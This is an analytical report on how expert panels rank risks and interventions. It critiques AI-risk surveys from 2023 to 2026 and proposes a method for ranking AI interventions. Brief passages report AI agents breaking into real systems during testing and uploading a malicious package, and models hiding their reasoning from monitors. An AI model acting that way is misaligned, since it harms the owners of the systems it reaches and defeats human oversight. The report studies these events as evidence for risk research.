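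An option is robust only against the uncertainties that analysts thought to vary. The plan's scenarios varied things like sea level, sinking land and storms, but the plan ran into trouble they did not cover. One of its central projects, a sediment channel at Mid-Barataria, grew to a cost of about $3 billion and met strong opposition from fishing communities. A new governor's administration cancelled it in July 2025, after the state had spent more than $500 million.

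Experts using this approach can also end up arguing about which futures to include instead of how probable they are. If one expert insists on including a three-metre rise in sea level, for example, few options will look robust. There is little evidence on whether plans made this way turn out better than ordinary ones.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also needs no probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between what it delivers and what the best option would have delivered. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The figures below show the results for the same three interventions.

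| Intervention | Regret if no pandemic | Regret if influenza | Regret if another virus | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccine stockpile | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Early-warning network | 8 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Ordinary clinics | 0 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

The network comes first, the stockpile second and the clinics last. A more cautious rule, ranking options only by their worst result, would put the clinics first because they always deliver 10.

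Under minimax regret, adding a candidate can change the order of the others. Suppose someone adds a coronavirus vaccine stockpile that delivers 130 if another virus causes the pandemic and nothing otherwise. The largest regrets become 70 for the network, 100 for the new stockpile, 120 for the clinics and 130 for the influenza stockpile. The clinics now rank above the influenza stockpile, although nothing about either has changed. An organiser could therefore reorder the list by adding a candidate that nobody intends to fund.

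Minimax regret also treats every future as equally important, however unlikely. If the panel added a one-in-a-billion catastrophe that only one option could prevent, that option would almost certainly win, so the rule makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse.

### What it is worth to find out

A panel that can't agree on a probability can consider paying to learn more. The value of information is the expected benefit of choosing after learning the answer, minus the expected benefit of the best choice available now. Suppose a study could establish whether the dissenter or the majority in the example is right. The panel would then avert the loss and gain 250 if the dissenter is right, or take the sure benefit of 10 if the majority is.

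| Chance that the dissenter is right | Best choice now | Expected benefit now | Expected benefit after the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The sure benefit | 10 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| 2% | The sure benefit | 10 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| 10% | Averting the loss | 29.5 | 34 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Averting the loss | 127.5 | 130 | 2.5 |

The study is worth most when the probability of catastrophe is about 2%, where the two interventions are nearly level. There it is worth almost half as much as the sure benefit. It would be worth nothing if no result could change the choice. This explains why research often ranks highly when experts disagree, as it did in the Copenhagen climate ranking of 2009. These figures are upper limits, though, because real studies rarely give a definite answer and the catastrophe may come while the panel waits. Researchers on a panel also have an interest in concluding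 that more research is needed, so organisers should ask which result would change the ranking.

Reversible steps are also valuable because they let a government act on what it learns. The Environment Agency's plan for protecting London from the Thames, which the British government approved in 2012, ties major decisions, such as replacing the Thames Barrier, to how fast the sea rises. A 2023 update brought forward the date for raising river defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. Building the largest defences at the outset would have protected London against a faster rise, but wasted a great deal of money if the sea rose slowly.

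### Whether these methods produce a ranking

Robust decision making gives decision makers a set of acceptable options and the conditions under which each one fails, but it does not rank the options by itself. Louisiana had to fit its projects into $50 billion, so it chose a package and assigned each project to an earlier or later period, without ranking them from 1 to 109. Minimax regret produces a ranking, but the order can change when candidates are added or removed. A panel can rank studies by the value of their information, but only after deciding how likely the dissenter is to be right, which is the probability in dispute.

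A panel can still publish a partial ranking, which puts one intervention above another only if that order holds under every aggregation rule and every probability that the panel takes seriously. Suppose the example with the dissenter had a third intervention with a sure benefit of 4. It would come last under the median, the geometric mean of odds and the mean, so the panel could confidently rank it last while leaving the order of the other two undecided.

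If the funder can afford two of the three interventions, the partial ranking is enough. If it can afford only one, it should decide openly how much weight the dissenter deserves instead of leaving that decision to whoever chose the formula.

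## Expert rankings of AI risks and interventions, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have asked several groups of experts to rate AI risks, safety practices and research areas. Most of these researchers ranked the items by applying a simple formula to the ratings, so the choice of formula and scale matters as much here as it did for the panel with one dissenter.

### Two early surveys of safety measures

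In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts at AI companies, universities and non-profits how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Five practices each had 98% support: assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders audit it, restricting how people can use it, and red teaming (having people try to make it misbehave).

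This could show a regulator that the practices were uncontroversial, but not which to require first. Respondents could support everything because they gave up nothing by agreeing.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to a ranking. They asked 76 experts to assess 27 measures and pick the combination they preferred. Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of experts agreed that these would work in each of four risk areas, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination. Asking for a combination makes experts leave some measures out, although these experts did not have to keep to a budget.

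### 105 research areas and 53 respondents

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) aimed to tell funders which technical research would reduce AI risk most per extra dollar. They listed 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025, but only 53 did.

Respondents rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

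Because respondents rated only areas they knew, each area got about five assessments on average. The top score, 21.25, went to predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. The table shows what would happen to each of the top six areas if one person had rated its importance a point lower.

| Research area | Importance ratings | Score | Place | Score after the change | Place after the change |
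|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 3 | 21.25 | 1st | 19.83 | 3rd |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | 20.22 | 2nd | 18.78 | 5th |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4 | 20.19 | 3rd | 19.13 | Tied 4th |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 19.70 | 4th | 19.23 | 4th |
| Testing hacking ability | 4 | 19.13 | 5th | 18.06 | Tied 8th |
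| Detecting hidden abilities | 16 | 18.59 | 6th | 18.33 | 7th |

If two of the three people who rated the top area had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have ranked sixth. Monitoring AI agents has much better support than the areas ranked above it, with nine ratings and little disagreement among them.

Averages of a few ratings are also more likely to be extreme than averages of many. The top two areas and the bottom three each had three importance ratings. Their places may still be right, but a funder should expect some of them to move towards the middle if more people rated them.

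Another problem is that many of those few respondents were probably rating their own field, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had cited as examples of each area. The survey was anonymous, so this can't be checked. But respondents don't seem to have simply praised whatever they worked on. They chose broad categories and then rated the areas inside them, so the three people who gave the top area a perfect score for importance probably also rated the limits of transformers (the design behind most language models), which averaged only 2.33.

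Twenty-nine areas had too few ratings to be ranked. They include everything under fairness, ethics and accountability, such as auditing, which nearly every expert had supported in 2023. They also include tests of whether AI can do AI research. A reader who saw only the ranking might wrongly assume that experts gave these areas low ratings.

### Why multiplying the ratings is a mistake

The numbers 1 to 5 in this survey are ordinal, meaning they rank the answers without fixing the distance between them, so "strongly agree" is more than "agree" by an unknown amount. Multiplying scores is meaningful only if they measure quantities with a true zero, such as metres or dollars. As with risk matrices, numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 could change the order of the products.

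In the survey's data, the order of two areas depends on where the rating scale starts. Controlling access to AI models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and making hardware tamper-proof scored 3.57 for both. On the scale from 1 to 5, multiplying the two ratings puts access control ahead, at 13.06 against 12.76. Subtracting one from every rating first puts tamper-proofing ahead, at 6.61 against 6.56. Both areas are near the middle of the list, and the same change barely affects the top ten, so this flaw is less serious there than the shortage of ratings.

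A more serious problem, which relabelling cannot fix, is that respondents rated how strongly they agreed. Agreement measures confidence, not the size of the effect. Someone could strongly agree that solving either of two problems would "significantly" reduce the risk, even if one solution would cut it by 5% and the other by 60%.

Multiplying would make sense if experts estimated actual quantities. Suppose solving problem A would cut the risk by 40%, but $10 million would get researchers only 1% of the way there. Solving problem B would cut the risk by 5%, and the same money would get researchers 20% of the way. If partial progress brings proportionate benefits, spending the money on A would cut the risk by 0.4%, while spending it on B would cut the risk by 1%. Experts would find these numbers hard to estimate, but a funder could at least see which ones they disagreed about.

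The formula also lowers the ranking of problems that need more than $10 million. Preventing an AI system from copying itself out of its developer's control scored 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which put it 58th of 76. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and suggest that governments fund them on a larger scale. Six of the ten areas with the widest gap between importance and tractability concern cybersecurity or the security of infrastructure.

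The broad pattern in the rankings is more reliable than the exact order. Eight of the top ten areas are meant to keep society from being surprised by dangerous abilities, and theoretical work on how neural networks learn is near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. That is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with publishing scores to two decimal places.

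### What 272 experts thought could go wrong by 2030

The largest attempt to rank AI risks, as opposed to research, is a Delphi survey that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts received feedback that included the panel's comments and AI-written summaries of those comments.

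The 24 risks included discrimination and cyberattacks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
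| 2. Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

The experts estimated the harm from each AI risk under two scenarios. Companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks in the "business as usual" scenario, and make cost-effective efforts to reduce them in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by their average level of harm under business as usual.

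| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

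"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident.

For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more. With mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

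The average severity has the same flaw as the promise score, because it counts the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as one point, the same as the step from "negligible" to "minor". A risk that was certain to kill a few dozen people would average 3.0, while a risk with a 40% chance of killing over a million people and a 60% chance of doing no harm would average 2.6 and rank lower. This seems to have affected the list. The experts gave AI misalignment (systems that act against human goals) about a 17% chance of catastrophe and false information 12.8%, yet false information is in the top five and misalignment is not.

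A funder who cares mainly about extreme losses should therefore rank the risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe. But even then the differences between the leading risks are small, and the 95% intervals of all five risks in the table overlap.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

An expert could count an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. These thresholds are equivalent only if a life is worth $100,000, the value Nancy Stokey of the 2004 Copenhagen panel used for poor countries. American regulators use more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to a loss of more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the financial threshold.

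The scale describes a loss of $100 billion as "economic collapse", though that is roughly what Hurricane Katrina cost the United States in 2005 and about 0.1% of annual world output. An expert who relied on the dollar figure could reasonably give unemployment or cybercrime a 10% chance of reaching the top level, while one who relied on the description would give a far lower chance. It is also unclear from the published scale whether losses from thousands of separate frauds count together as one catastrophe.

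The organisers originally set the threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after testers pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that every year, but they left the level below unchanged. A loss of $50 billion therefore doesn't fit any level.

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but those forecasters were judging an event that kills about 800 million people. They also argue that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but the Metaculus question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so that comparison is loose as well.

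Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap. A virus engineered with AI's help would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies could cause either. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the chance of the most likely risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the combined probability.

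The experts also did not estimate how much AI adds to each risk. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes instead of AI alone. If they would change little, AI may be involved in dangers that would exist without it. Environmental harm and inequality are the obvious examples, since both were large problems before chatbots existed.

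### Who answered

The organisers found experts through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they know they invited, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about its dangers, and that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Many panelists are among the paper's 188 authors, so the long author list is not an independent endorsement of the results.

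Participants decided for themselves which risks they were expert in. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Each risk therefore has its own panel, and a high rating may mean either that the risk is serious or that its specialists are anxious. In the German and Austrian Delphi surveys, people who rated their own expertise highest were the most optimistic about technology. People who specialise in a danger may instead be biased towards pessimism.

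The published probabilities are means, so a minority of experts with high estimates may have raised them. If seven experts out of ten gave dangerous capabilities a 5% chance of catastrophe and three gave it 60%, the mean would be 21.5%. The real answers may be spread more evenly, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. They have published the data, so anyone can recalculate the list using the median.

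### Severity and "top concerns" don't match

At the end, every participant chose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of participants, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (both 21.6%). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern. Relying too much on AI ranked 8th for concern and 20th for severity.

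Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks that are in the news when they lack expertise, or may care about things that the severity scale leaves out. A simpler reason to expect a mismatch is that the severity ranking compares ratings from different groups of specialists, while the list of concerns comes from one group choosing among all 24 risks. The list of concerns is therefore the fairer way to compare risks, though it doesn't measure their size.

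Neither list shows a majority view, since even the most common concern was a top-three choice for just over a quarter of the experts. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities are in the top five of both lists, so their high ranking is the study's most reliable finding.

### The missing question about what works

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by perceived danger. The biggest gap, which they acknowledge, is that they did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They recommend a separate Delphi survey on mitigations.

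In the scenario with mitigations, experts put the chance of catastrophe about 60% lower for competitive dynamics and about 45% lower for dangerous capabilities. This difference is weak evidence that races are easier to stop, because the organisers deliberately left the mitigations unspecified, fearing that details would skew the answers. One expert may have imagined an international treaty, and another a voluntary code. Saeri and colleagues add that the largest risks also had the most room to fall.

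A funder could reasonably spend more on a risk that stays high after mitigation, because cheap measures aren't enough, or less, because nothing works. The study can't help the funder decide which.

### How the authors defend the ranking

Saeri and colleagues chose AI specialists over proven forecasters because they thought only specialists could tell 24 technical risks apart. They describe the percentages as a summary of expert belief, not measured frequencies, and the 10% line as a convenient reference point. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, a co-author, describing the risks as "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now". Slattery told MIT Sloan's magazine that the team was not claiming they would definitely happen.

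This is a good defence of a list of topics, but the team also uses the numbers to judge whether the risks are tolerable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. In its announcement, MIT Sloan puts AI risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Such thresholds come from fields like dam safety, where engineers estimate the chance of failure from a particular dam's condition. The experts' beliefs about AI have not been checked against events, so they are a much weaker basis for the comparison.

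The risks may still deserve serious attention even if the experts' estimates are far too high. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, while American dam regulators become concerned when the yearly chance of failure exceeds roughly 1 in 10,000. If the experts had exaggerated the danger a hundredfold, the chance would still be about twice that threshold. Errors that large would make the ranking unreliable, though, because differences of a few percentage points determine its order.

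### Rankings of mitigations

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey at RAND in which 24 American experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were. The experts were not very optimistic about any of them, and they became more sceptical about the feasibility of most as the rounds went on. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what the least promising.

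The RAND result can be consistent with the 2023 survey, in which nearly everyone supported outside audits, because the two studies asked different questions. Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, while the RAND researchers asked about laws that might make companies do it. An expert can think that audits are an excellent idea and that Congress will never require them. A ranking that includes feasibility is more useful to a lobbyist who has only a year to work, but it goes out of date when the politics change.

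The RAND report appeared in March 2026, but the experts were surveyed in January and February 2025. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for over two weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The experts' forecast may still hold, because this is not the comprehensive legislation they had doubted. But the government imposed restrictions, which they had rated among the least promising measures, before most voluntary alternatives had matured.

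*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, collects research proposals that conference participants broadly agreed on, but does not rank them. The organisers drew partly on the International AI Safety Report, and four of the 14 members of their steering committee also contributed to its 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, so the two documents can be expected to agree. A funder can use the Singapore document to check that a topic has broad support, but not to choose between two topics that do.

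### What 2026 brought

Three developments in 2026 bear on these rankings. The first is that AI agents entered real computer systems while developers were testing them. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

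AI systems also became much better at hacking. In April, a model for the first time beat a small, weakly defended test network belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. By December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no defenders, and had some extra access because of a setup error.

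Third, people are finding it harder to monitor what AI systems are thinking. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when someone asks them to.

At first glance, the early rankings did well. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents ranked tests for deception third, monitoring of AI agents fourth and tests of hacking ability fifth. Saeri and colleagues' experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the three most severe risks and as their top concern. Uuk and colleagues' respondents favoured incident reporting, and a breach in 2026 showed why it is needed. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health insurance portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information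 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The rankings also had gaps. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how much good dangerous-capability tests would do, but not whether the tests could cause harm. Anthropic's incidents happened during this kind of test. The 105 areas seem to have included nothing specific about keeping a model's written reasoning readable, because O'Brien and colleagues drew up the list in 2024, before models that reason at length had spread. They acknowledge that new problems with such models had appeared by the time they published.

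### Why this is a weak test

The experts in the MIT survey were sensible to rank cyberattacks near the top, but the ranking showed little foresight. Anyone who followed AI closely in early 2025 could see that models were getting better at hacking. In November 2025, during the survey's final round, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate attacks on about 30 organisations.

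The comparison also starts from the events and looks for matching items, which almost guarantees some success. O'Brien and colleagues' list ranks monitoring AI agents 4th and preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control 58th. A reviewer could match an agent that leaves its test environment with either item, and so count the same incident as a hit or a miss. "Dangerous capabilities" in the MIT survey is broader still, since it covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. Like the WHO's "Disease X", it would fit almost anything that went wrong.

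Nobody seems to have also checked how the risks ranked near the bottom, such as fraud, discrimination and overreliance, developed in 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether the highly ranked risks grew faster.

The rankings and the events may also share a cause. Many survey respondents work at the institutes, companies and universities that test AI models, and they study what they think is important. More tests of hacking ability will turn up more hacking incidents, including incidents that the tests cause. If the same effort had gone into measuring how AI affects people's trust in each other, the events of 2026 might have seemed to vindicate the experts who chose the loss of a shared reality.

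None of the incidents came close to the harms the experts were rating. The threshold was 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, and a million deaths or $100 billion in the MIT survey. The break-ins show that agents can gain unauthorized access, which makes some severe scenarios more plausible, but they can't establish whether the chance of a catastrophe from cyberattacks was 21% or 2%. The MIT survey's five-year period ends in September 2030, and even then, one catastrophe or none would leave most of its 24 estimates untested.

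Tractability ratings are even harder to check. Respondents rated the monitoring of AI agents 4.22 out of 5, meaning they expected $10 million to bring measurable progress within two years. Monitoring then became harder. The respondents may have been wrong, the money may never have arrived, or researchers may have made progress while the models changed faster. Determining which happened would require records of how much funders spent on each area and what researchers achieved with the money.

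## Running a panel to rank AI interventions

The large AI surveys of 2023 to 2026 collected ratings of dangers, research areas and safety measures, but none collected estimates of how much harm a particular programme would prevent for its cost, which a funder or ministry needs to know. The nine steps below are a way to get those estimates. Most published guidance on running panels comes from medicine and ecology. Even in health care, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice of method, so some of the steps rest on judgement.

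### 1. Name the decision, the budget and the date

The organisers should write one question that a finance official would recognise, such as "Which interventions should the ministry fund with $50 million in June 2027?", and name the official who will use the answer. British policy makers mostly ignored the themes from their foresight programme, and Japan adopted its first science plan five months before the completion of the survey that might have informed it.

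The decision date limits how elaborate the panel can be. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for collecting estimates. A ministry that must decide in June should start by January. If nobody can say what spending the ranking might change, the organisers should not go ahead with the panel.

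### 2. List interventions, not risks

A workable item names who will act, what they will do and what it will cost, so a risk such as "loss of control" can't be an item. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) wrote each item as an actor and an action, such as news publishers labelling content made with AI.

Suppose intervention X addresses a risk with a 12% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and cuts that chance by 1% of itself. Intervention Y addresses a risk with a 3% chance of the same loss, and cuts it by 10% of itself. Each costs $10 million. The expected saving is the chance of the loss, times its size, times the share of the chance that the intervention removes:

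X: 12% × $100 billion × 1% = $120 million

Y: 3% × $100 billion × 10% = $300 million

The benefit-cost ratios are 12 and 30. A panel that ranked the two risks would have put X's risk first and directed the money to the option with the lower ratio.

Real panels could easily make the mistake of ranking risks instead of interventions. In the scenario with mitigations, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 5% to 12% for all 24 AI risks. The most dangerous risk was therefore only about 2.4 times as likely to end in catastrophe as the least dangerous, while two interventions can easily differ tenfold in how well they work. If panellists can score an item without knowing who would spend the money, they are still ranking risks.

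### 3. Gather candidates widely and keep the rejected ones

A panel can save work by drawing its first options from earlier lists. Uuk and colleagues assessed 27 measures, O'Brien and colleagues 105 research areas, and the RAND researchers 11 kinds of law and policy. An open call for suggestions should follow, because people outside the field think of different options. Members of the public suggested the options that Barnett and colleagues studied, including 31 ways to reduce political manipulation with AI.

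The organisers should archive every candidate they drop. Nobody has followed up the items that the horizon scans rejected, so we don't know whether those panels chose well. In *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a 35-item checklist for health panels, Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) ask authors to list each item they changed or removed, and to say why and at what stage.

Thin coverage is a warning sign. O'Brien and colleagues noticed midway that some categories had few responses and invited 45 more experts, but some gaps remained. It is also a bad sign if most items on the list come from the organisers' own contacts.

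### 4. Mix specialists, outsiders and tested forecasters

Jiang and colleagues cite advice to recruit 10 to 20 experts. A panel of 15 might have six people who have run programmes like the interventions being ranked, five specialists from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity, public health and law, and four forecasters with a tested record. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts were more accurate on AI, superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, and overall they tied.

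The guidance conflicts on whom to choose for a panel. *Reference Case Methods* favours subject knowledge over training in probability. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland, who leads the conservation scans, and the ecologist Mark Burgman point out that highly regarded experts often judge no better than novices, and they want experts tested. A mixed panel lets the organisers publish each group's estimates separately.

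Test questions are worth including, but the organisers should also report the results with all experts weighted equally. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), Cooke's method of weighting experts by their performance on test questions supported decisions throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Organisers can keep drawing new questions with checkable answers from an active volcano, but AI catastrophes have provided none.

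Each panellist should state, for each intervention, whether they or their employer would gain from its funding. The organisers can then recalculate the results without those who would gain. The organisers should also ask people who decline the invitation why, as Jiang and colleagues advise. If most decline because they think the danger is exaggerated, the panel will probably overstate the risks, however its answers are combined.

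### 5. Ask for probabilities and effects

Words such as "likely" are not enough to express uncertainty, as the engineer Granger Morgan argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*. Panellists can give a low value, a high value, a best estimate and a confidence level for each quantity, as in the Great Barrier Reef trial.

Jiang and colleagues recommend asking doctors separately how patients would do with and without a treatment, because doctors see both. This works badly for small effects on rare events. For example, X cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 12% to 11.88%. An expert who rounds to whole percentages would answer either 12% and 12%, which makes X look worthless, or 12% and 11%, which makes it look worth $1 billion. The organisers should instead ask for the chance without the intervention, then ask "Of 100 such catastrophes, how many would this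 prevent?" They can then calculate the chance with the intervention and show it to the expert to check.

Experts give better answers about things they can observe, so it helps to break an intervention's effect into parts. For a programme of outside testing, the organisers could ask how many of 20 dangerous flaws in a new model the testers would find before release, and how many of those the developer would fix. If the experts answer eight and four, they estimate that the programme would remove a fifth of the flaws.

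Experts also need an option to say they have no basis for an answer. If nearly everyone gives 10% for nearly every item, they are guessing, and the organisers should rewrite the questions or drop the items.

### 6. Exchange reasons between private rounds

Panellists should answer privately, discuss, and then answer privately again. In the reef trial, most people who revised an estimate this way became more accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that 15 minutes of discussion was enough for two quantities. At that rate, discussing 15 interventions with two quantities each would take nearly four hours.

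When experts disagree, the facilitator should find out why. Some will have read the question differently, which a better definition fixes. Others will disagree about the evidence, and a study might settle that. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' disagreements about who should be responsible for a risk were mostly about values, which no study can settle.

A panel ranking AI interventions should not aim for consensus. In the Delphi survey behind the ACCORD checklist, support for an item on public involvement was 87.5% in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76% in the third. The threshold for acceptance was 80%, so a one-round survey would have accepted the item. Organisers should worry if answers converge without anyone offering a new reason.

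### 7. Report the results under several aggregation rules

Suppose everyone accepts the 12% chance for X's risk, but five experts think that X would prevent 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 12% of catastrophes.

| Rule | Combined effect of X | X's expected saving | Better buy, if Y saves $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | $120 million | Y |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | $175 million | Y |
| Mean | 3.1% | $372 million | X |

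One expert decides the order under the mean, so the organisers should publish all three results and that expert's reasons.

They should also calculate each expert's expected saving before averaging. Suppose one expert gives a risk a 20% chance and an intervention a 1% effect, and another gives 4% and 9%. On a $100 billion loss, their expected savings are $200 million and $360 million, which average $280 million. Averaging the chances and the effects first gives 12% and 5%, and a saving of $600 million, which is far more than either expert's estimate. Readers can't detect either problem in a report that gives only one number per item and omits the individual estimates.

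### 8. Publish tiers with the minority views

Three tiers are enough: fund now, test or study first, and don't fund from this budget. An item belongs in the top tier if it clears the funder's cut-off under every rule, and in the bottom tier if it misses it under every rule. The rest go in the middle tier.

Sorting interventions into tiers suits the level of agreement that panels can reach. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases they rated extremely vulnerable but only 14% of those they rated moderately vulnerable. Exact ranks are also unstable. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, one person's rating could move the top research area from first to third.

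Each item needs a paragraph on the minority view, giving the number of panellists who hold it and their reasons. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) lists a variant, the policy Delphi, whose purpose is to capture dissent. If the organisers overrule the panel, they should say so, as Gattrell and colleagues did when they restored the item on public involvement.

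The tiers have failed if nearly everything is in the top one, as it would have been in the 2023 survey of safety practices.

### 9. Set dates for scoring and redoing the list

Nobody can tell after a year whether a forecast of a 12% chance of catastrophe was accurate, so the panel also has to make forecasts that can be checked sooner. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area. A panel can turn these indicators into questions with deadlines, such as whether outside testers will examine the next model from each of the five largest developers before its release.

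A panel could sensibly score its first forecasts after six months and redo the whole list after twelve. At the rates the UN panel cites, the software tasks that AI can complete will become three to eight times as long in a year. The RAND researchers published their Delphi results about 13 months after the last answers came in, which would be too late for this schedule. The list should be redone sooner if there is a serious incident or a major new law.

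Funders can learn more by choosing among middle-tier items by lottery, since the unfunded items then make a fair comparison group. They can also check past judgments against results. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey finished judging in March 2025 what $10 million could achieve in two years, so funders can check those answers in March 2027 for any area that received the money. This probably won't happen unless a named person has the budget to do it.

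### When X overtakes Y

Y's expected saving is 2.5 times X's, so X would rank above Y if any one estimate moved in X's favour by more than that factor. In the table, only the estimates from the X and Y example change.

| Change | X saves | Y saves | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | $300 million | Y |
| X's risk has a 21.5% chance | $215 million | $300 million | Y |
| Y's risk has a 1% chance | $120 million | $100 million | X |
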